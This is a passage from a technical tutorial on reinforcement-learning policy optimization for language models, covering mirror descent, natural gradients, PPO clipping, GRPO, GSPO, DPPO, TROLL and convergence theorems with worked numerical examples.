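In the running example with η = 1, Z is 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.649 + 0.1 × 2.718 = 1.302, and the new probabilities are the same as after the natural gradient step. The expected reward therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.336 again, at the cost of a KL divergence of 0.072. The difference between 0.336 and 0.072 is 0.264, which is log Z. (The figure of 0.064 given earlier for this step is the divergence with the old policy first.)

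For tabular softmax policies, mirror descent and natural policy gradient always give the same update, up to a rescaling of the step size. In discounted problems the step sizes differ by a factor of 1−γ, because the natural gradient update has ηA/(1−γ) in the exponent. Replacing Q-values with advantages doesn't change the update, because it multiplies every action's weight in a state by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by the normalizer Z.

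For other policy classes, the natural gradient only approximates the mirror descent step. Suppose training can only add w times a feature to the starting logits, where the feature is 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. With η = 1, the natural gradient gives w = 0.353, while the exact mirror descent step within this class gives w = 0.337. With η = 0.1, the values are 0.0353 and 0.0351.

For a neural policy, one would usually take several gradient steps on the mirror descent objective. The first is an ordinary policy gradient step, because the KL divergence is smallest at the current policy and so has zero gradient there. The penalty affects the update only from the second step on, so an algorithm that collects new data after every gradient step gets no benefit from it.

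Mirror descent works with any Bregman divergence, D_h(p‖q) = h(p) − h(q) − ∇h(q)·(p−q), where h is a convex function called the mirror map. Setting h to negative entropy gives the KL divergence. Setting h to half the squared length of the probability vector gives an update that adds η times the Q-values to the probabilities, then moves to the nearest valid distribution. In the running example with η = 1, this update takes the policy from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), then to (0, 0.05, 0.95), and then to choosing C with certainty.

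*On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (Li and Wei, 2026) proves that the squared-length rule reaches an optimal policy in finitely many steps for any constant step size. With KL divergence, the policy only approaches an optimal one, and near the end its error shrinks by a factor of about e^{−ηΔ} per step, where Δ is the smallest gap in value between an optimal action and a suboptimal one. Other maps, such as the Tsallis entropies with an exponent below 1, converge more slowly, at a polynomial rate. These results assume finite problems and exact values. KL divergence is more practical for language models because the divergence between two distributions over responses can be computed token by token, by summing the token divergences along each response and averaging over responses. The squared-length rule would need a projection over every possible response.

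### Why large steps can fail

A policy's advantages describe what happens if it departs from its usual behaviour once and then returns to it. A new policy departs many times. The performance difference lemma gives the exact effect:

$$V^{\pi'}(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}_\rho,\ a\sim\pi'(\cdot|s)}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The proof sums γ^t[r(s_t,a_t) + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)] over the steps of a trajectory generated by the new policy π′. The V^π terms cancel between neighbouring steps, leaving the total discounted reward minus V^π(s_0). Given s_t and a_t, the expected value of each bracket is the old policy's advantage, A^π(s_t,a_t).

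The advantages in this formula come from the old policy, but the states come from the new one, which has not yet collected any data. Algorithms therefore use the old states instead and maximise the surrogate objective

$$L_\pi(\pi')=V^\pi(\rho)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_\rho,\ a\sim\pi'(\cdot|s)}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The surrogate has the right value and the right gradient at π′ = π, but becomes unreliable further away. Consider a model that answers in two tokens, each of them a or b. The responses ab and ba earn 1, aa earns 0.5 and bb earns 0. The model gives b a probability of 0.1 in both positions, and its policy class does not let the second choice depend on the first. In either position, switching from a to b is worth 0.35 on average, because the other token is probably a. If training raises both probabilities of b together, the surrogate and the true reward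 part ways:

| Probability of b | Surrogate's prediction | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.640 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.625 |
| 1.0 | 1.215 | 0 |

The best probability is 1/3. The surrogate keeps rising beyond that point and eventually exceeds the largest possible reward, because its advantages are calculated as if the other token were still usually *a*.

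Sham Kakade and John Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) was an early method with a guarantee against this. It finds a policy π′ that scores well under the surrogate, then moves only part of the way to it, to the mixture (1−α)π + απ′. The predicted gain is proportional to α, while the surrogate's error is at most 2εγα²/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value, over states, of the average advantage of π′. A small enough α therefore guarantees improvement whenever the surrogate predicts a gain. With γ = 0.99 and an average advantage of ε in every state, the guaranteed improvement is largest at α = 0.0025, which means the new policy follows π′ in only one decision out of 400. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the mixture is also awkward to store, because every iteration adds another policy to it.

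Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound from mixtures to arbitrary stochastic policies:

$$V^{\pi'}(\rho)\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi')-C\,\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. The constant can be derived from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Let D be its largest value in any state. The visitation distributions of the two policies then differ by at most 2γD/(1−γ) in total, and the new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 2D·A_max in size. Multiplying these and dividing by 1−γ bounds the surrogate's error by 4γA_max D²/(1−γ)². Pinsker's inequality, D² ≤ KL/2, turns this into the bound above.

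An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every step can never make the policy worse, provided the advantages are exact. But with γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, the constant C is 19,800. For a step with the KL divergence of the running example, 0.064, the penalty would be more than 1,200, although no value can exceed 100. Schulman and colleagues did not use this penalty in practice because it would make the steps very small.

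Language model training usually has no discounting, so γ = 1 and this bound is uninformative. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a version for responses of at most T tokens, with a penalty of 2ξT(T−1)D², where ξ is the largest absolute reward. The penalty is zero for T = 1 because the whole response is then a single action, taken in response to a prompt that does not depend on the policy, so the surrogate is exact. For T = 1,000 and rewards up to 1, the penalty exceeds 1 once D exceeds about 0.0007. Qi and colleagues also prove a bound based on the average distance along a response, which is tighter for long responses.

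Treating the response as one action removes this error but makes the new policy's reward harder to estimate from old responses, because each response must be weighted by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, that ratio is about 21,000, so a few responses can dominate a batch. The surrogate uses a separate ratio for each token, which is much less noisy.

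### A constraint, a penalty or clipping

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. It maximises the surrogate subject to an average KL divergence of at most δ, since a separate limit for each state would be impractical. In their experiments, Schulman and colleagues found that the average worked about as well as the maximum. With the quadratic approximation from the last section, the constrained step is

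$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{\dagger}g}}\;F^{\dagger}g.$$

The square root is the step size η. In the running example, gᵀF†g is the variance of the reward, 0.11, so δ = 0.01 gives η ≈ 0.43.

With a penalty and a fixed η, the KL divergence of a small step is roughly ½η² times the variance of the advantages, which changes during training. If a reward model's scores were ten times larger, a step with the same η would have a hundred times the KL divergence, whereas a constrained step would not change. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) says that TRPO uses a constraint because no single penalty coefficient works well across problems, or even throughout one run.

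Their own method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), avoids the second-order computation. One variant adjusts the penalty after each update, halving it if the measured KL divergence is less than two thirds of a target and doubling it if the divergence is more than one and a half times the target. The better-known variant limits the probability ratio u = π_θ(a|s)/π_t(a|s) by clipping. It maximises the average of

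$$\min\big(u\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where Â is the estimated advantage, ε is usually about 0.2, and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. There are four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio u | Value of the term | Effect of its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | At most 1+ε | uÂ | Raises the action's probability |
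| Positive | Above 1+ε | (1+ε)Â | None |
| Negative | At least 1−ε | uÂ | Lowers the action's probability |
| Negative | Below 1−ε | (1−ε)Â | None |

Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it removes a gradient only when the ratio has already moved too far in the direction that the advantage favours. If a good action has become less likely by mistake, with a ratio of 0.5, it keeps its full gradient, which pushes its probability back up.

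Switching off a gradient does not keep the ratio in range. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL divergence could not exceed about 0.02 per token. In the running example, with exact averages, ε = 0.2, one logit per response and very small gradient steps, C reaches its limit first, at a probability of 0.12, and B soon reaches 0.24. A's probability is then 0.64, which is still above its lower limit of 0.56. The objective continues to push A down, and the softmax passes the lost probability to B and C. Training stops at about (0.56, 0.30, 0.14), with B 50% more likely than at the start and C 41% more likely, although the nominal limit was 20%.

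PPO's first gradient step on each batch starts at a probability ratio of u = 1, where nothing is clipped, so only the learning rate limits the size of that step. Once an action's ratio has left the clipping range in the direction its advantage favours, its term in the objective has zero gradient and can't move the ratio back. PPO also clips only the ratios of actions in the batch, so the rest of the distribution can change without triggering clipping. In a large network, all tokens share parameters, so an update for one token can change the probabilities of all the others.

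Clipping nevertheless did best in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. Clipping scored 0.82 at ε = 0.2, compared with 0.74 for the best adaptive penalty, 0.72 for the best fixed penalty, and −0.39 for no limit at all. It was somewhat sensitive to its setting, scoring 0.70 at ε = 0.3. Clipping takes only a few extra lines of code. For a language model, it also needs only the old and new probabilities of each token the model produced, while an exact KL divergence needs the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which has about 152,000 entries for the Qwen3 models.

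Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipped objective but changes the source of the advantages. PPO normally trains a separate value model, often as large as the policy itself. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in response i gets this advantage. If one of eight responses is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its advantage is 2.65 and the others' is −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update insensitive to the scale of the reward, as TRPO's constraint does. It also acts like a larger step size on prompts where the rewards hardly vary.

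### The two KL penalties in RLHF

The limit on each step is easy to confuse with the RLHF penalty towards a fixed reference model, because both use KL divergence and the policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model. The notation adds to the confusion, because the PPO paper uses β for the coefficient of the penalty towards the current policy, which is 1/η here.

With both penalties, each step maximises

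$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_t),$$

and the same calculation as before gives

$$\pi_{t+1}\ \propto\ \pi_t^{\,1/(1+\eta\beta)}\ \big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)^{\eta\beta/(1+\eta\beta)}.$$

The new policy is a weighted geometric average of the current policy and a fixed target, π_ref·exp(r/β) divided by its normalising sum. A larger η puts more weight on the target, so the policy approaches it in fewer steps. The target depends on β but not on η, so with exact updates the policy converges to the same limit whatever the value of η.

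In the running example, let the reference be the starting policy and set β = η = 1. After one, two and three steps, the starting probabilities have been multiplied by exp(r/2), exp(3r/4) and exp(7r/8), before normalising. This factor approaches exp(r), so C's probability never exceeds 0.209. With β = 0 and the same η, each step is still small, but the steps add up, and C's probability reaches 0.986 after ten steps.

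A limit on each step gives no lasting protection against a faulty reward model, because the policy can drift arbitrarily far in small steps. The penalty towards the reference limits the final distance, but if β is small it permits large, unreliable steps during training. Some training recipes periodically replace the reference with the current policy. This also changes the optimization target, and its consequences need a separate theory.

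### Tests of other limits on language models

Qi and colleagues argue that probability ratios are a poor measure of how much the policy changes when the vocabulary is large. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, far outside PPO's clipping range, although only about 0.01 of probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81, which is within the range for ε = 0.2, although 0.19 of probability has moved.

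Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's one-sided rule but sets a token's gradient to zero when a measure of divergence exceeds δ. The simplest measure is the change in the sampled token's probability, |π_θ − π_t|. Using it is equivalent to clipping the ratio with a range of δ/π_t instead of ε. With δ = 0.15, a token with probability 0.99 may change by about 15%, while a token with probability 0.0001 may rise by a factor of about 1,500.

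The first tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable algorithm should get close to 100% on them. DPPO did, but two methods without a limit collapsed, even though learning rates in this kind of training are as low as 10⁻⁶. Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise one of the failing methods. It was enough to block updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again.

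Language model training typically generates responses with one program and computes gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. Many implementations recompute the old probabilities with the training program and measure the ratio from those. In these tests, switching a stable version of DPPO to the recomputed probabilities made its training collapse. The improvement bound also requires measuring from the policy that generated the data, and skipping the recomputation saves about a quarter of the training compute.

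In five larger experiments, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 problems, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Qi and colleagues also compared the two on preference data, using scores from a reward model, and DPPO again reached higher rewards on both Gemma-2-9B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Qwen3 model then had a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses. The reward curves are good evidence that DPPO is the better optimiser, but not that people would prefer its responses.

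Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, who include several of DPPO's developers, keep its measure of distance but replace the on-off rule with a smooth one. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

$$1-\mathrm{sign}\big(\hat A\,(u-1)\big)\,\frac{|\pi_\theta-\pi_t|}{\delta}.$$

The factor falls gradually to zero as the token approaches the limit. Beyond the limit it is negative, so the gradient pulls the token back, a correction that PPO and DPPO lack.

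The DRPO experiments compared five methods in six settings, using models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. Two of the settings used low-precision arithmetic, which increases the mismatch between the two programs. DRPO matched or beat the other methods' best accuracy in all six settings, while GRPO and an earlier smooth method based on ratios were often unstable, especially at low precision. Training with no limit was sometimes better than training with a poor one, but its accuracy eventually dropped in three settings, with the largest drop, from 0.25 to 0.17, on Qwen3-4B. These results qualify the earlier finding that a limit is essential, since training without one can go well for a while but is not dependable.

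Ordinary KL and total variation penalties did worse than DRPO. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the penalties' gradients on individual sampled tokens, which again depend on ratios or switch abruptly. This result concerns penalties estimated from samples, so it does not contradict the exact mirror descent step. A variant that applied the correction only outside DPPO's limit did about as well as full DRPO, so most of the gain seems to come from pulling back tokens that have passed the limit. The paper gives DRPO's threshold as 12.5, but this may be the penalty coefficient rather than δ. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so if δ were 12.5, the factor would always lie between 0.92 and 1.08 and would never reverse a gradient.

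*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth et al., 2025) limits the KL divergence between the old and updated policies' full next-token distributions at each token. If an updated distribution exceeds the limit, TROLL replaces it in the objective with the closest distribution within the limit. This projection is a weighted geometric average of the old and updated distributions, so projecting a mirror descent step, π_t·exp(ηr)/Z, gives another mirror descent step with a smaller η. Gradients pass through the projection, so tokens at the limit still contribute to the gradient. An extra term pulls the network's output towards the projected distribution. To save memory, TROLL stores only the most likely tokens, five to ten of which usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

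Becker and colleagues replaced clipping with this projection in five algorithms. The table gives the final success rates on a collection of mathematics tests, after training on a separate set of mathematics problems:

| Algorithm | Qwen3-8B, clipping | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clipping | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.541 | 0.551 | 0.313 | 0.350 |
| Dr.GRPO | 0.549 | 0.546 | 0.317 | 0.359 |
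| PPO | 0.508 | 0.591 | 0.319 | 0.349 |
| GSPO | 0.000 | 0.580 | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.520 | 0.578 | 0.311 | 0.344 |

TROLL does better than clipping in nine of the ten comparisons, but its gain with GRPO on the stronger model is only one percentage point, and clipping is slightly ahead with Dr.GRPO. On code generation, the gains with GRPO are larger, between 7 and 18 points. The two methods restrict about the same share of tokens, so TROLL's advantage does not come from restricting more of them. The experiments cover only models of up to 14 billion parameters and rewards that a program can check.

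Together these studies make a good case against a fixed range for token ratios, but a weaker one against clipping in general. DPPO is a form of clipping whose range depends on the token's probability, and its one-sided rule comes directly from PPO.

### Ratios for tokens or for whole responses

GSPO, the algorithm that failed with clipping in the TROLL experiments, changes the unit of clipping. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that if the reward belongs to the whole response, then so should the ratio. They use

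$$s(y)=\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\Big)^{1/|y|},$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. When each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, s is 1.01, while the ratio for the full response is 21,000. GSPO clips s and gives every token in a response the same weight, whereas GRPO weights each token by its own ratio.

The range for s has to be far narrower than for token ratios. Zheng and colleagues let s fall by 0.0003 or rise by 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the token ratios in GRPO. The probability of a 1,000-token response can then fall to about 0.74 times its old value or rise to about 1.49 times. The logarithm of s is the average log-ratio per token. For responses of equal length, its expected value under the old policy is minus the KL divergence per token. GSPO's rule is therefore a noisy check on the KL divergence of the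 response, based on a single sample.

In a comparison on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The difference was especially important because the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. After one gradient update, about 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same response had changed, which changed individual token ratios sharply. GRPO needed a special procedure to reuse the old choices, and GSPO did not. The Qwen team later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

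The theoretical argument for GSPO is less convincing than the results. Zheng and colleagues criticise GRPO for misusing importance weights, which correct an average for the fact that its samples come from a different distribution. But the correct weight for a response is the full ratio, and GSPO takes the |y|-th root of it, so its weights no longer make that correction. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared two versions of GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, one with the weights and one with only the clipping rule. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the weights had little effect in that experiment and that most of the benefit came from clipping.

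This also suggests that GSPO's score of zero in the TROLL table came from particular settings. Becker and colleagues tested smaller models without mixtures of experts, and several groups have since used GSPO for long tasks. *ACLArena* (2026) uses it at every stage of training agents on a sequence of tasks, citing its stability over long trajectories, and *Glasseek* (2026) builds on it to train search agents. Neither choice is evidence from a controlled comparison, but both would be odd if GSPO usually diverged.

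Because GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, it cannot treat parts of a response differently. If one step in a long solution has changed sharply, GSPO either keeps the whole solution or drops all of it. *HISPO* (2026) raises this objection and divides responses into segments instead. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that the narrow clipping range can slow learning. Zheng and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, that allows a separate advantage for each token but still computes the size of the ratio from the full response. When all tokens share one advantage, as in GRPO, GSPO-token is identical to GSPO.

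## Convergence when the policy is unrestricted

The objective is not concave, so an algorithm that repeats a good step can still stall on a plateau before it reaches the best policy. The simplest case to analyze is the tabular softmax class, which places no real restriction on the policy, with every advantage known exactly. In this case, the natural policy gradient converges to the best policy at a rate that does not depend on the number of states.

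### The main theorem and its proof

Agarwal and colleagues start from the uniform policy and take natural gradient steps with any fixed η. After T steps,

$$V^{\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_T}(\rho)\ \le\ \frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,T},$$

where V* is the value of an optimal policy π* and |𝒜| is the number of actions.

The proof begins by solving the update for the advantage, which turns it into a log-ratio:

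$$A^{\pi_t}(s,a)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a|s)}{\pi_t(a|s)}+\log Z_t(s)\Big].$$

The performance difference lemma expresses the gap between π* and π_t as an average of these advantages, over the states and actions that π* produces. Averaged over the actions of π*, the log-ratio is a difference of two KL divergences, so

$$V^{\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\star}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_t)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{t+1})+\log Z_t(s)\big],$$

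where d* is the visitation distribution of π*. Now add up the gaps for the first T policies. Each step's second KL term cancels the next step's first one, and what remains is at most KL(π*‖π_0). For a uniform π_0 that is at most log|𝒜|.

The log Z terms must be bounded separately. Z_t(s) is the average of exp(ηA/(1−γ)) under the current policy. Since the average advantage under that policy is zero, Jensen's inequality gives log Z_t(s) ≥ 0. The average of the old policy's advantages under the new policy in state s is ((1−γ)/η)·[KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + log Z_t(s)], which is never negative. By the performance difference lemma, no step therefore lowers the value of any state. With starting states drawn from d*, each step improves the value by at least (1−γ)/η times the average of log Z_t. Values never exceed 1/(1−γ), so the log Z terms contribute at most 1/(1−γ)² in total to the sum of the gaps. Dividing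 by T bounds the average gap, and because values never fall, the last policy's gap is no larger than the average.

This argument puts no upper limit on η because a tabular policy can improve in each state separately. The two-token policy in the earlier example, which a long step ruined, had to treat its second token the same way whatever the first one was. A change that helped after one first token therefore did harm after the other.

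Take γ = 0.9 and a target accuracy of 0.1, on a scale where values go up to 10. If η is at least (1−γ)² log|𝒜|, the first term of the bound is no larger than the second, and

$$T=\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\epsilon}=\frac{2}{0.01\times0.1}=2{,}000$$

steps are enough, whatever the number of states or actions. The required η is 0.011 for three actions and 0.11 for 50,000. With a smaller step the number of actions matters again: for three actions and η = 0.001, the bound asks for about 12,000 steps. The theorem also counts only steps. Each step has to evaluate every action in every state, so the total computation still grows with the problem.

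The uniform start is the least realistic assumption for a language model. The proof also works for any other starting policy π_0 that gives every action positive probability, with the average of KL(π*‖π_0) replacing log|𝒜|. When a prompt has a single best response, its KL term is log(1/p), where p is the probability π_0 gives that response, so a better pretrained model gives a better bound. In the running example, this term is log 10 ≈ 2.3.

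### How slow the plain gradient can be

For plain gradient ascent on the same softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues prove convergence but give no rate. They also require training to start in every state with positive probability. To get a rate, they add a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. The resulting bound on the number of steps is proportional to |𝒮|²|𝒜|²D²/((1−γ)⁶ε²), where |𝒮| is the number of states and

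$$D=\max_s\frac{d^{\star}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

is the distribution mismatch coefficient, with μ the distribution of starting states in training. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where training starts only 0.1% of the time, D is at least 100 and the bound is at least 10,000 times larger than for D = 1.

Some dependence on D is unavoidable for methods that look for a small gradient. The proof uses a chain of H + 2 states with four actions per state and a reward only at the far end, and the policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves. If H = 600 and the policy chooses the action that leads towards the reward with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's value is at least 75 below the best. The natural gradient avoids this problem because it cancels the visitation weights. In the state next to the reward, the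 action that leads to it has a large advantage however rarely the policy gets there, and improvement spreads backwards from that state. But an agent that learned from samples would almost never reach that state, so it could not reliably estimate the advantage. Assuming exact advantages therefore leaves out the problem of exploration.

A better upper bound for one algorithm does not prove that another is slower, because the second bound may simply be loose. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, settled the matter with a lower bound. They construct problems with at most three actions per state on which the plain softmax gradient needs at least

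$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The gradients are exact, and both the starting policy and the distribution of starting states are uniform. D is therefore at most |𝒮|, and poor coverage of the states cannot be the cause.

The delay comes from a chain in which each state depends on earlier ones. The best action in a state gives no immediate reward and leads to an earlier state, while the other actions give an immediate reward of about 0.5. Until the policy has learned to act well in the earlier states, the best action looks like the worst one, and the gradient keeps lowering its probability. By the time its advantage turns positive, its probability is tiny, and so is its gradient. Li and colleagues show that the time needed for each state is at least about the 1.5th power of the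 time needed for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, ten such links turn 1,000 steps into about 1,000⁵⁸. The natural gradient also lowers the best action's logit during the delay, but it can then raise the logit at a speed that does not depend on how small the probability has become.

The construction is a worst case for long tasks. It needs γ above 0.96 and a very large number of states, and the paper doesn't specify the constants. When a model gives one answer to each prompt, there is no chain of states to learn one after another, and the plain gradient is slow because of the ordinary plateau around a policy that rarely gives the best response.

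### Faster rates

With a bound proportional to 1/T, guaranteeing ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many steps, which is slow when high accuracy matters. The bound can also be much larger than the true gap. In the running example with η = 1, the bound after ten steps is (2.3 + 1)/10 = 0.33, but the true gap is 0.007. After 20 steps the true gap is 0.00005.

The error here shrinks by a nearly constant factor per step, which is called linear convergence. In *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm*, Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2021) prove that this always happens eventually, with a constant step size and no change to the algorithm. The 1/T theorem implies that after some number of steps the policy's values are within a fraction of Δ of the optimum, where Δ is again the smallest gap in value between an optimal action and a suboptimal one. From then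 on, every suboptimal action is worse than the best by nearly Δ at each step, so its probability shrinks by about the factor e^{−ηΔ} derived earlier for mirror descent. They also prove that the error cannot shrink faster than this in problems with a single state. In the example, Δ is 0.5, the difference between C and B, and the factor is 0.61. If B's reward were 0.99, the factor would be 0.99, and halving the probability of B relative to C would take 69 steps. Many prompts have several responses of nearly equal quality, and for those the 1/T bound can be more informative.

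Larger steps speed this up. As η goes to infinity, the natural gradient step becomes policy iteration, a classical method that switches to the best-looking action in every state at once. Policy iteration multiplies the error by at most γ per iteration, so with γ = 0.9 it reduces an error of 10 to 0.1 within 44 iterations, compared with the 2,000 above. Khodadadian and colleagues use this connection to choose increasing step sizes that give a linear rate from the start. Li and Wei recount that Guanghui Lan and Lin Xiao proved the 1/T rate for a wide range of mirror maps, that Xiao obtained a linear rate by increasing the step size geometrically, and that Johnson and colleagues achieved the factor γ with adaptive steps. In the limit of infinitely small steps, Müller and Montúfar prove linear convergence for both Kakade's and Morimura's versions of the natural gradient.

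Large steps work this well only when the values are exact. Suppose we estimate B's reward in the running example as 1.1 when it is actually 0.5. A step with η = 1 raises B's probability to 0.38, which later steps can easily correct. A step with η = 100 raises it to 0.99998, and C then needs 22 steps of size 1 with correct rewards to overtake B.

### A penalty towards a fixed reference

Regularisation also gives a linear rate. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) adds β times the policy's entropy to the objective. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and rewarding it is equivalent, up to a constant, to penalising KL divergence from the uniform policy. For any step size η up to (1−γ)/β, the error in the regularised Q-values shrinks by a factor of 1−ηβ per step. At the largest allowed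 step size, this factor is γ, the rate of policy iteration.

However, the algorithm converges to the best regularised policy, whose true value can be as much as β log|𝒜|/(1−γ) below the optimum. With γ = 0.9, three actions and β = 0.01, this bound is about 0.11. Guaranteeing an error of ε on the original problem requires shrinking β in proportion to ε, and for a fixed small η the number of steps is then again of order 1/ε, with an extra logarithmic factor. The gain is clear when the regularised policy is the one wanted, as in RLHF, where the reference is the pretrained model and the penalty is part of the goal.

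For a single prompt the rate follows quickly from the earlier formula for a mirror descent step with both KL penalties. The new policy is a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the best regularised policy π*_β, so

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{1}{1+\eta\beta}\,\log\pi_t(y)+\frac{\eta\beta}{1+\eta\beta}\,\log\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y)+\text{const}.$$

Subtracting log π*_β(y) from both sides leaves

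$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y)}=\frac{1}{1+\eta\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y)}+\text{const}.$$

The constant is the same for every response, so it drops out when we compare two of them. The error in the log-probability of one response relative to another therefore shrinks by exactly 1/(1+ηβ) per step. With η = 1 and β = 0.5 the factor is 0.67. If the reference is the starting policy, the running example goes as follows:

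| Steps | Error in log-probability of C relative to A | Probability of C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.166 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.270 | 0.404 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.325 | 0.462 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.366 | 0.504 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.373 | 0.510 |

The limit is far from the unregularised optimum of 1, because a penalty of this strength deliberately keeps the policy close to the reference.

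Cen and colleagues apply the natural gradient to the regularised objective, which amounts to replacing the penalty towards the reference with its linear approximation at the current policy. For a single prompt, each step then multiplies the error by 1−ηβ, or 0.5 with the same settings. This is faster, and at ηβ = 1 it reaches the limit in a single step. Above 1 it overshoots, and above 2 the error grows, whereas the factor 1/(1+ηβ) stays below one for every η.

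### Convergence of the policy itself

With a KL penalty there is only one best policy. Without it, several actions may tie, and the policy could keep shifting probability among them even as its value approached the optimum. For a single prompt with exact rewards, the policy does converge, because the update multiplies the probabilities of equally good responses by the same factor. If B and C both had a reward of 1 in the running example, B would stay twice as likely as C, and the policy would approach (0, 2/3, 1/3). With several states, two actions that are equally good under the best policy can have different Q-values during training, so their ratio keeps changing.

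Li and Wei prove that the policy converges to a single optimal policy for any constant step size. The main condition is that the value errors over all steps have a finite sum. The 1/T bound does not guarantee this, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the proof uses faster rates near the end of training. The result for the softmax natural gradient dates from 2025, and Li and Wei cover many mirror maps with one argument. With KL divergence, every optimal action keeps a positive probability in the limit. This is somewhat reassuring for language models, where a prompt can have many good answers, but it again depends on exact values.

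### When the rewards come from samples

Training a language model never reveals the reward of every possible response. Cen and colleagues show that, with inexact Q-values, convergence stays linear until the gap to the optimum reaches a floor proportional to δ, the largest error in any Q-value. But with few samples δ is not small, because the algorithm has no information about responses it has not tried.

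Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, write out what the natural gradient does in this case. If the algorithm samples one response y, the update raises that response's logit by

$$\eta\,\frac{r(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$$

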